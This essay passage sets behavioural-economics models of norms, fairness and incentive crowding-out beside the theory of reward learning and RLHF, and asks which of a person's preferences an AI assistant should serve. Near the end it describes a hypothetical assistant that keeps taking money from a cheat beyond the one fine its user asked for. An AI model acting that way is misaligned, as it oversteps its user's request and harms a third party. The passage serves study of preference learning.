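Experimenters have taken Hausman's side in practice, by adding norms to the utility function. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber did this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). In their model a person's utility from an act *a* is, in its simplest form,

*U* = *m* + γ*N*(*a*)

where *m* is the money she gets, *N*(*a*) is how appropriate people in general consider the act, and γ (gamma) is how much she cares about that.

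Krupka and Weber measured *N* separately instead of inferring it from what players did. They described a dictator game to people who were not playing it and asked them to rate each possible act from very inappropriate to very appropriate. Raters earned money for giving the answer most other raters gave, so they had a reason to report the shared view rather than their own.

Krupka and Weber compared two games with the same possible final outcomes. In one, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the other, each starts with $5, and the dictator may give money or take it. A dictator who wants to end with all $10 can do nothing in the first game but has to take $5 from a stranger in the second. Raters judged taking the money to be worse than not giving any.

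Suppose that on a scale from −1 to 1, an equal split rates 0.8 in both games, and ending up with all the money rates −0.7 in the first game and −1 in the second. An equal split costs the dictator $5. In the first game it raises *N* by 1.5, so she splits equally if γ is above 3.33. In the second it raises *N* by 1.8, so she splits equally if γ is above 2.78. More people should therefore split the money in the second game, where keeping it all means taking it, and in the experiment more did. Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts no difference, because the final payoffs are the same. The ratings also provide the independent evidence that was missing from List's explanation of how dictators behave when they are allowed to take money.

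In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov measured γ, how much a person cares about following rules. Each participant walked a figure across a computer screen past a series of traffic lights. The rule in the instructions was to wait at each red light until it turned green. Waiting cost the participant money, breaking the rule brought no penalty, and there was no traffic. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov used the time each person spent waiting as the measure of γ.

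The researchers then put people who had waited for similar lengths of time into the same groups for a public goods game, without telling them how they had been grouped. Contributions held up in groups of rule-followers and declined in groups of rule-breakers. Rule-followers also gave more in the dictator game. Concern for others cannot easily explain the connection, since nobody benefits from a figure waiting at an imaginary light. Obedience to the experimenter might explain it, because an obedient person would both wait at the light and give whatever she thought the experimenter expected.

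Neither study shows whether people follow a norm on principle or because they dislike disapproval. γ covers both motives, much as the duty term does for voters.

### *Homo moralis*

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull built a more specific kind of principle into a utility function. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), they described a person who partly asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff to someone who does *x* while the other player does *y*. Her utility is

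*U* = (1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*)

where κ (kappa) is between 0 and 1. The first part is what she actually gets. The second is what she would get if the other player did the same as her. With κ at 0 she is *homo economicus*, and with κ at 1 she considers only what would happen if everyone did likewise, as Immanuel Kant's ethics is often taken to require. The ethical voters in models of turnout ask a similar question about rules for a whole electorate.

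In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator gives her 3 in both parts, so *U* is 3. Defecting against a cooperator gives her 5 in the first part and 1 in the second, because she would get 1 if both defected, so *U* is 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. The other two cases work the same way.

| Her choice | Her utility if the other cooperates | Her utility if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
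| Cooperate | 3 | 3κ |
| Defect | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

Against a defector, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3κ ≥ 1, which means κ ≥ 1/3. Against a cooperator, it is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4κ, which means κ ≥ 1/2. Cooperation is therefore a best choice against any opponent once κ reaches 1/2, although at exactly 1/2 she is indifferent if the other player cooperates. This assumes that players must choose one act or the other. If they can randomise, she will always cooperate against a cooperator only when κ is at least 2/3, because defecting occasionally gains her more than she would lose if both players did it.

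Her reasoning differs from an altruist's because neither part of the function includes the other player's payoff. An altruist who values the other's money at a fraction *f* of her own cooperates with a cooperator when 3 + 3*f* ≥ 5, so *f* must be at least 2/3. She cooperates with a defector when 5*f* ≥ 1 + *f*, so *f* need only be 1/4, because she gives up 1 and the other player gains 4.

Alger and Weibull derived the function by asking which preferences would survive natural selection when people cannot see each other's preferences but are more likely than chance to meet others like themselves. They proved that *homo moralis* resists invasion when κ equals the degree of this sorting. The degree is 1/2 between siblings who inherit their preferences from one parent or the other at random, which is exactly the threshold in this game when players do not randomise. It is zero among strangers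 who meet by chance, so selfishness survives.

The function does less well as a description of behaviour. With κ between 1/3 and 1/2, a player cooperates if she expects the other player to defect and defects if she expects him to cooperate. Experimental subjects usually do the reverse. The function also fails to explain the last-round fines in public goods games. If everyone contributed and were willing to fine free riders, there would be nobody to fine, so the second part of the function gives a player no reason to pay for a fine. The cost of fining also lowers the first part.

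In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2024), Boris van Leeuwen and Alger therefore estimated κ together with α- and β-like weights on being behind and ahead. They found one group of people who combined Kantian morality with inequality aversion and another who combined it with spite, so people who consider what would happen if everyone did the same can apparently still resent someone who is doing better.

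### When incentives weaken the motive

In all the models so far, a fine only makes an act less attractive. But if people behave well because of a norm, a fine may also change how they see the act. Suppose arriving late to collect her child is worth 15 shekels to a parent, but she would pay 20 to avoid the guilt. She comes on time. If her guilt stayed the same, a fine of 10 shekels would give her even more reason to be punctual. But if the fine makes lateness seem like a service she is buying, and her guilt shrinks to 2, the fine and the guilt total 12 shekels. That is less than the 15 that lateness is worth to her, so she comes late.

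Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported such a result in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They recorded late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres rose over the next few weeks to about twice their previous level, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. There was no similar rise at the other four centres, which had no fine.

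Another possible explanation requires no guilt or norm, only selfish parents who learned something from the fine. Before the fine, parents did not know what a centre might do if they were often late, and it might have asked them to take their child elsewhere. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini discuss this possibility. The study also covered just ten centres in one city, which is little evidence for such a widely quoted result.

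The same researchers found in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) that small payments can backfire too. Pairs of Israeli school pupils went door to door collecting for charity. Pairs who heard only a speech about the importance of the cause collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were also promised 1% of what they raised, paid by the researchers rather than from the donations, collected 154. Pairs promised 10% collected 219. The larger payment made up most of the lost effort, so a payment may weaken one motive and still work if it is large enough.

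Blood donation is the oldest example. Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying donors would drive away people who gave out of public spirit. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested this on Swedish students in 2008. Among women, 52% were willing to become donors without payment, but only 30% were when offered about $7. Payment made no significant difference among men. At real blood drives, however, incentives have usually worked. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies in 2013 and found that 18 of 19 incentives had raised donations. Many of the incentives were gifts or vouchers, which may feel less like a wage than cash does.

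In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player, the agent, 120 points. The agent could pass some to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one passed. The principal could first require the agent to pass a small minimum. Many agents passed less when the principal set a minimum, and principals who set no minimum usually earned more. Attempts to replicate this laboratory result have had mixed success.

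In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. Some agents again gave less to a principal who controlled them, but the loss was usually smaller than what the principal gained from the minimum. In questionnaires about imaginary workplaces, however, the same participants objected to control about as strongly as Falk and Kosfeld's participants had. When the researchers then ran the game with a flat fee, so that nobody's choices affected anybody's earnings, control again did the principal more harm than good. People seem more willing to punish distrust when it costs them nothing, which is a reason to be cautious about survey evidence of crowding out.

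## Inferring what people want from what they choose

A day-care manager who misjudges why parents arrive on time may set a fine that makes more of them late. Designers of software that acts for people face a similar problem, because the software needs a numerical target and nobody can write down everything a person wants. They usually use reward learning, which trains a system to estimate a numerical reward from people's choices or judgments and then maximise it. This reward is what economists call a utility function, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it as they do, from preferences that are complete and transitive. The method therefore starts from the preference-satisfaction model.

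### From choices to a reward

Reward learning has four steps:

1. Collect choices, such as which of two answers a reader preferred or which route a driver took.
2. Assume a model of how people choose. It gives the probability of each choice for any reward function the person might have.
3. Find the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.
4. Train the system to act so that it gets as much of that reward as possible.

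The second step needs some allowance for error. If people always chose the better option, one pair of contradictory choices would rule out every reward function. Most researchers therefore assume Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always. For two options, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ(*U*(A) − *U*(B))))

Here ρ (rho) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Most papers call it β, but β already stands for the dislike of being ahead. When ρ is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. If A is better by one unit, she chooses it 73% of the time when ρ is 1 and 95% of the time when ρ is 3.

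Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each time a person looks at an option, she perceives its value plus a random error, and that she takes whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, her choices fit the formula exactly. Economists call this the logit model and have long used it to study how people choose between forms of transport.

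As with other utility scales, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The predicted choices stay the same if we add 10 to every reward, or if we double every reward and halve ρ.

### Where language models use the formula

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out an early method for inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000, and the formula for comparing two options dates from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's work in 1952. The formula's best-known use today is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually a second language model altered to produce a single score. The developers then train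 the first model to write answers that score highly.

Developers use the Boltzmann formula to train the reward model. If the model scores the answer a person chose at 2 and the answer she rejected at 1, the formula gives her choice a probability of 73%. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the penalty 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

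ρ does not appear in this calculation because the scale of the scores absorbs it. This amounts to assuming that every rater is equally reliable on every comparison. Developers usually also pool the raters' comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when raters want different things, the fitted reward can act as a hidden rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's.

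RLHF is now only one part of how developers refine a language model. Lambert explains that it mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. In a separate stage, developers reward the model for answers that a program can check, such as correct solutions to math problems, which requires no theory of how people choose.

### Learning from refused offers

Suppose a system observes a responder in many ultimatum games, each to split 10 units. She refuses an offer of 2 half the time, as students typically do, and always accepts 5.

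Its designers first assume that she cares only about her own payoff. Accepting 2 is then worth 2 to her and refusing is worth nothing, so they have to treat every refusal as noise. The formula gives a refusal rate of one half for offers of 2 only if ρ is 0, but then it predicts that she also refuses 5 half the time. If ρ is 1, it predicts that she accepts 5 more than 99% of the time, but also that she accepts 2 about 88% of the time. No value of ρ fits her responses to both offers. If the system has seen equal numbers of the two offers, the best fit is a ρ of about 0.47, which predicts that she refuses 2 28% of the time and 5 9% of the time.

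Now the designers allow for inequality aversion. Accepting 2 leaves her 6 units behind the proposer, so by Fehr and Schmidt's formula it is worth 2 − 6α to her. She is equally likely to accept or refuse, so this must equal zero, and α is 1/3. Accepting 5 leaves no gap and is worth 5, so she would almost always accept it if ρ is 1 or more. To estimate ρ more precisely, the system would need to see how she responds to another offer, such as 3. Accepting 3 is worth about 1.67 to her, so she would accept it 84% of the time if ρ is 1 and 97% if ρ is 2.

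If the system later bargains for her using the first reward function, it accepts 1 unit out of 10, because its designers have classed her refusals as slips and 1 is more than nothing. With the second, accepting 1 is worth −1.67, so it refuses.

Inequality aversion is one of several explanations that fit. The table gives four, with the value to her of accepting each offer instead of refusing it. With ρ at 2, all four predict that she refuses an offer of 2 half the time and accepts an offer of 5 more than 99% of the time.

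| Why she refuses | Value of accepting 2 | Value of accepting 5 | What would help her get what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes having less than the proposer, with α at 1/3 | 0 | 5 | Refuse offers below 2, even if a computer drew them at random |
| She is spiteful, and each unit the proposer gets bothers her as much as losing a quarter of a unit | 0 | 3.75 | Refuse offers below 2, and pay 1 unit whenever it costs someone else more than 4 |
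| She follows a norm against accepting unfair offers, and breaking it feels like losing 2 units | 0 | 5 | Refuse very low offers that a person chose, but accept them from a random device |
| She wants only money, but wrongly thinks that refusing brings a new offer, worth 2 on average | 0 | 3 | Explain the rules, and accept anything above zero |

Even if a system should serve whatever she wants, it cannot infer from these refusals what that is. Whether it should help her act on spite is a separate question.

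Further experiments could distinguish between the four explanations. Offers from a random device would separate the norm from inequality aversion, and a chance to harm a poorer stranger would reveal spite. If she stopped refusing once somebody explained the rules, she had most likely made a mistake. But all these tests work only if she usually tries to get what she wants.

### Why more behaviour does not settle it

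Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They supposed that the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so watching her longer would add nothing. The observer must split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes.

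Any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, because some planner would turn it into exactly those actions. If an assistant doesn't know which reward function is right, then whatever it does, it could fall short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any course of action under any reward function.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

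- She is perfectly rational, and her only aim at each moment is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

These three explanations are short because each adds only a line or two to a description of the person's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because a planner and a reward function together determine the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to add more. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of those bids would have to include how much of each was due to bias.

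Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward and assume that the person always does the opposite of what her planner selects, the predicted behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer. On this reading, the responder wants unfair deals but refuses half of them.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. But even if an explanation and its opposite are equally short, the observer can't choose between them.

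People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people seldom pursue the opposite of what they want. A system that infers preferences needs such assumptions too, and its designers have to supply them.

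The process behind a choice may also be evidence of what a person wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She stays in, which is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will. If we could see that her reasoning used the cards and ignored his manner, we would know that she wanted the money. But to apply this to a human brain, we would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards.

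### Modelling errors as the result of limited thought

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the Boltzmann-rational model of choice for treating every error as random. Real errors follow patterns. People choose differently when only the description of the options changes, and they usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Designers could add every known bias to the model, but they would miss those that psychologists have not yet found.

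Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource-rational models instead, which assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. Under such a model, people make more errors where thinking is harder, and a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what a person wants. They suggest that these models may avoid the identifiability problem, since they assume that people don't systematically work against themselves.

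If so, it does this by adding a normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. They had considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply, partly because it seemed to require that people's goals match those of evolution. A resource-rational model also doesn't settle the case of the responder. Refusing 2 units takes little thought, so the model would treat most of her refusals as evidence of what she wants. But they may come from habit, as some fines on free riders may, and the model doesn't show whether she would keep the habit on reflection.

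*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a more modest change, varying ρ so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less, but someone still has to decide which comparisons those are.

Some errors come from differences that are hard to notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) multiplies the effect of a reward difference on a choice by the attention people pay to it. A difference of 4 with attention at 0.05 produces the same 55% majority as a difference of 0.2 with full attention. Raters who split evenly between two answers may therefore think them equally good, or may have missed a serious flaw in one. Choices alone are not enough to separate the effect of reward from that of attention, or from habits such as favouring the first answer shown.

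Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B the second best and C the worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, because only the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right in every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so a standard reward model scores B highest.

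Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Even if each model had one true score, chance would produce some circular patterns, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third does better against the first than expected from those two results. On Xing's measure, such patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it could also have come from combining votes by different people on different questions.

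### Describing the options more fully

A reward function that includes only money cannot represent a norm against unfair offers, however many choices the system observes. Designers can add features such as fairness or helpfulness, much as economists added other people's payoffs to the utility function. Modeling the responder requires such features, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify several limits to this approach.

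The usual kind of reward function scores each moment based only on the current situation and action, then adds up the scores. It cannot reward keeping a promise unless the description of the situation includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories can, but it can also fit any sequence of choices. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one such function assigns 1 to that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. Hodgson's objection applies here too, and so does the remedy of restricting the features before looking at the choices.

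Other features are hard to define in terms of what a system can observe. To judge whether an act was helpful, the system has to infer what the other person was trying to do, which is the original problem again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned much of what words like "helpful" mean from text, though they think this knowledge needs to be part of a more structured model of human reasoning.

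A single score also assumes that preferences are complete, but someone may be unable to rank poverty in a democracy against material security without political freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person judges the options by each value separately, combines those judgments as far as she can, and then acts. They regard preferences as the product of this process, so a system that learns only the final ranking may fail to predict her choices in new situations.

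### Asking people

The simplest way to find out why the responder refused is to ask her. Her answer may help a lot, but it is one more piece of behaviour, and to use it we must also assume that she knows her reasons and reports them honestly.

How much we learn from asking people what they want also depends on the question. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who first rated how much seven qualities of an AI's responses mattered to them, from 0 to 100. They then had several conversations and together rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Nearly everyone wanted the same things in the abstract. The average rating was 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factual accuracy, so we can learn little from these ratings about how people differ.

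People who gave a quality higher priority tended to prefer answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not prefer answers that scored higher on measures calculated from the text. Concrete complaints were more informative than these priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

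Information about the individual improved predictions of which answer a person would choose by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general like improved them by 1.11 points. The participants differed from each other in stable ways, but had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate those differences well.

### Choices or instructions for an AI delegate

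The question becomes practical when people let AI agents shop or invest for them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare instructing such an agent to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. They add that independent mistakes that fall equally in both directions need not distort prices in a large market, but mistakes shared by many agents can.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences better through instructions or through past choices. Their 267 American subjects each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices of a similar kind. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted a subject's new choices from the first 13, and another predicted them from the written instructions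 alone. Subjects' bonuses could depend on the agents' decisions, so they had a reason to write clearly.

| What the predictor used | Correct predictions of new choices |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the subject | 65% |
| Claude with the subject's instructions | 71% |
| Claude with instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude with the 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

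The three-point advantage of choices over people's own instructions was statistically significant. Just two choices predicted as well as those instructions, as long as they were not easy choices that nearly everyone makes the same way. The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices, so the problem was mainly what people wrote, not the use of written instructions.

Individual results differed widely from the average. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had a larger advantage among people who more often contradicted expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice between gambles. Subjects were poor at telling which method suited them. When one of the two agents was more accurate and subjects had to pick between them, only 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

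These figures measure how well an agent copies a person, including her mistakes. If a subject chose a lottery in the second round because she misread it, the agent scored a point for choosing it too. The lotteries also involved only the subject's own money. An agent trained on them would learn how much risk the responder likes, but not whether to accept an offer of 2 units out of 10 on her behalf.

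Ellis and Huang found similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when the models received both the choices and the instructions, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT did so 49% of the time.

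## Which of a person's preferences a system should serve

A system that predicted a person's choices perfectly and made them for her could still leave her worse off. Someone who pays a dollar to fine a cheat ends up a dollar poorer, and the dictator in a dictator game loses a dollar for every dollar she gives away. If people act on preferences that are not about themselves, a system can satisfy those preferences without making them better off, so its designers have to decide whether it should serve people's preferences or their welfare.

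### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Economists who assess public policies often treat satisfying people's preferences as the same thing as improving their welfare. In cost-benefit analysis, they measure how much a policy benefits people by how much those people would pay for it. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) gives two reasons why the two are not the same. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and even self-interested people may prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false.

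Hausman and McPherson still think economists can use preferences, as fallible evidence of welfare. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three conditions under which a choice is good evidence:

1. The person has true beliefs about her options.
2. She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
3. She is trying to benefit herself.

In one of Hersch's examples, a mildly hungry person gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. She knows what she is doing and that she will stay hungry, but she isn't trying to benefit herself. Her choice is evidence of what she wants, but not that staying hungry is good for her. The same is true of many fines, votes and gifts, so the third condition excludes much of the behaviour that contradicts the self-interest model.

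Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concludes that where preferences are not good evidence of welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them. He was writing about public policy, where officials decide on other people's behalf. The conclusion is less convincing for an assistant whose user asks it to buy a stranger lunch. The assistant has reason to help because the money is hers and because the stranger will benefit, and neither reason depends on her own welfare.

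Another problem for the evidential account is that nobody can check its second and third conditions without some idea of what is good for people. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch replies that platitudes support other measures of welfare just as well, and cannot settle which to trust when the measures disagree. In a study of colonoscopies, patients' preferences depended largely on the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure took. A patient may therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if it ends less painfully, whereas a measure that adds up pain from moment to moment would rank the shorter one higher. Surveys of happiness have faults too, since people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being happier with their lives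 as a whole.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that the three conditions often fail, which Hausman admits. He argues instead that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, those a person can form with accurate information and careful judgment. This theory handles mistaken preferences well. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes a man with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug but, if informed, would prefer the one that would cure him. But the woman with the sandwich has no mistake to correct. Fumagalli accepts that philosophers disagree about preferences unrelated to a person's own life, but argues that this doesn't discredit the theory, since many preferences are not like that. His defence helps least with donors, voters and people who pay for fines, who often have these disputed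 preferences and whose behaviour is where the two models of motivation differ most.

### Four objectives and three requests

Suppose a woman has an assistant that can spend her money and act for her. Its designers could tell it to pursue her material interest, or to satisfy all her preferences, including those about other people. They could also filter her preferences first. The economist John Harsanyi, who built a moral theory on preferences, proposed the best-known filter. He wanted to "exclude all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" (quoted in Fumagalli).

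Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend a fourth objective, in which a system follows norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They suggest that a good assistant admits it may not know what the user wants, and leaves the decision to her when the options are hard to compare. It may put her lasting values ahead of a passing request. If she wants to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to dissuade her and refuse to harm someone directly.

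They do not discuss the three requests in the table, so its last row applies their general principles.

| Objective | "Spend $1 to fine the cheat $3" | "Help me vote" | "Give $100 to this stranger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her material interest | Refuse, unless the fine will earn her more than $1 later | Advise her to stay at home | Refuse, unless the gift brings her something in return |
| Everything she prefers | Pay | Help | Give |
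| Her preferences without malice | Depends on why she wants the fine | Help | Give |
| Norms of a good assistant | Pay, if he did cheat and the rules allow fines | Help, without steering her towards a candidate | Give, once it is clear that nobody is deceiving her |

An assistant that pursues a person's material interest serves her poorly. It would keep her from voting because her expected gain is a tiny fraction of a cent, even though she knows this and still wants to vote. It would also harm others by making her a free rider in a one-shot public goods game.

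An assistant that serves all her preferences grants the three requests, but it may grant them in the wrong way. If its designers fit the function *u* = *m* − *c*/2 to her choice, it will favor spending a dollar whenever that costs the cheat more than two. After paying for the fine she requested, it would look for other ways to make him poorer. She probably wanted him to lose money because he cheated, but the function doesn't include that reason.

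Her other two requests are ambiguous in the same way. If someone else has already paid the stranger's bills, whether the assistant should send less money depends on whether she gives to help him or for the warm glow. If she votes only so that she won't have to tell her friends she didn't, helping her avoid the subject with them might serve her as well as driving her to the polling station.

### Removing malicious preferences

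In public goods games in Muscat and Athens, some players paid to fine people who had contributed more than they had. An assistant that served all of its user's preferences would impose such fines for a user who wanted them. Harsanyi's filter is meant to exclude antisocial preferences like this one.

Fumagalli reports an objection to such filters, that what is good for a person and what is moral are separate questions. A spiteful man may really be better off when his rival fails. If so, ignoring his spite gives a less accurate measure of his welfare. Designers can still refuse to help him, but they need to defend that limit on moral grounds.

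The filter is also hard to apply to the woman who fines the cheat. Harsanyi excludes preferences based on resentment, and Fehr and Gächter think anger drives people to fine free riders. Taken literally, the filter would remove much of the motive that kept contributions high in their experiments. Designers could exempt people who want to uphold a rule, but someone acting on principle and someone who enjoys hurting others may pay for the same fine.

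Designers could filter acts more easily than motives, for example by allowing fines only on people who contributed less than the group's average. The assistant would then help a spiteful user fine a free rider, and it would refuse a user who wanted to fine an average contributor to encourage larger contributions. Those errors may be acceptable, but the designers would be applying a rule about fair punishment instead of judging which of the user's preferences to serve.

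*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) finds the same difficulty in other filters. Some economists exclude choices that people make under the influence of addiction, and others use the preferences people would have with full information. Someone still has to decide what counts as a distorting condition or as full information, and the preferences themselves don't determine the answer. Harsanyi wanted to leave the decision with the person as far as possible. He held that a drug user's true interest depends on the user's own judgment after careful thought, even if the user lacks the willpower to act on it. This keeps outsiders' values out of the decision about the drug, but the decision to trust the user's calm judgment over his cravings still depends on them.

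### When concern for others counts twice

A system that serves several people has to combine their preferences. Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to do this, which he sets out in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He assumed that each person's preferences are rational, that the moral preferences of whoever is judging are rational too, and that A is morally better than B if at least one person prefers A and nobody prefers B. It follows that the judge must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with equal weights if the judge also treats people equally.

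Harsanyi accepted that most people's preferences are not completely selfish. That causes trouble for the sum. Suppose a system has $10 to divide between Ann, who gets *a*, and Bob, who gets *b*. Ann values only her own share. Bob values 0.6*b* + 0.4*a*. Adding their utilities gives

*a* + (0.6*b* + 0.4*a*) = 1.4*a* + 0.6*b*

A dollar given to Ann adds 1.4 to the total and a dollar given to Bob adds 0.6, so the system gives Ann all $10. Bob's utility is then 4, compared with 5 under an equal split and 6 if he had received all the money. If he had been dividing it himself, he would have kept the whole $10, because he values his own dollar at 0.6 and hers at 0.4. The system gives him nothing because he cares somewhat about Ann, though not enough to give her any money himself. If he had been as selfish as she is, the total would have been *a* + *b*, and the system would have had no reason to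 favour either of them.

The result is this extreme because each dollar is worth as much as the last. If we replace *a* and *b* with their square roots, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, the system gives Ann $8.45 and Bob $1.55. Bob himself would have given her $3.08, and the system would have given two selfish people $5 each.

The problem doesn't seem to come from the scale we chose for Bob's utility. If we multiply his utility by *s* in the original example, a dollar for Ann adds 1 + 0.4*s* and a dollar for Bob adds 0.6*s*, which is more only if *s* is above 5. Harsanyi thought we can compare two people's utilities by imagining ourselves in each one's place, with that person's tastes and background, and assuming that people's basic reactions are otherwise much alike. Nothing about Bob suggests that his satisfaction should count more than five times as much as Ann's.

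Malice has the opposite effect. If Carl values *c* − 0.5*a*, his utility and Ann's add up to 0.5*a* + *c*, and Carl gets everything. People who understood such a system would have a reason to hide their concern for others and pretend to be spiteful. Harsanyi's filter would remove Carl's spite and restore the even total of *a* + *c*, but it would not help Bob.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed ignoring concern for others in social evaluation, whether it is kind or malicious. He meant concern that makes a person's preferences differ from his own welfare, which resembles Sen's commitment. If Bob values Ann's money purely on principle, Ng's rule ignores that preference and adds up only welfare, so Bob no longer loses by caring. But if Bob feels happier when Ann does well, as in Sen's sympathy, her gain really does benefit them both, and the system still gives her all the money. If anything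 is wrong with that division, it is the unfairness to Bob, which a theory that only adds up welfare does not take into account.

Ng's rule makes sense for a system that divides money between people, but not for one that acts for Bob alone. If Bob asks his assistant to send Ann a present, his concern for her is the reason for the request. One practical solution is to ignore people's concern for others when deciding what each person gets, and then let them give away as much of their share as they like.

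A similar confusion can arise when developers pool ratings to train a language model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users, when asked, say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Developers can add up these answers to estimate how much immediate enjoyment the model would bring. But the total does not show that users approve of the model, because the same people might object to it if asked to consider the law and the writers' interests.

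### Who chooses the norms

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives developers three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell defines preferences broadly, so that "they cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future".

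On this definition, many complaints about preferences are really complaints that designers left some preferences out. If a user cares about honesty, or about not becoming dependent on her assistant, those are preferences too. The assistant that went on impoverishing the cheat had the wrong function and placed too much confidence in it. An assistant that followed Russell's second principle would have had a reason to ask before doing anything beyond the fine she requested.

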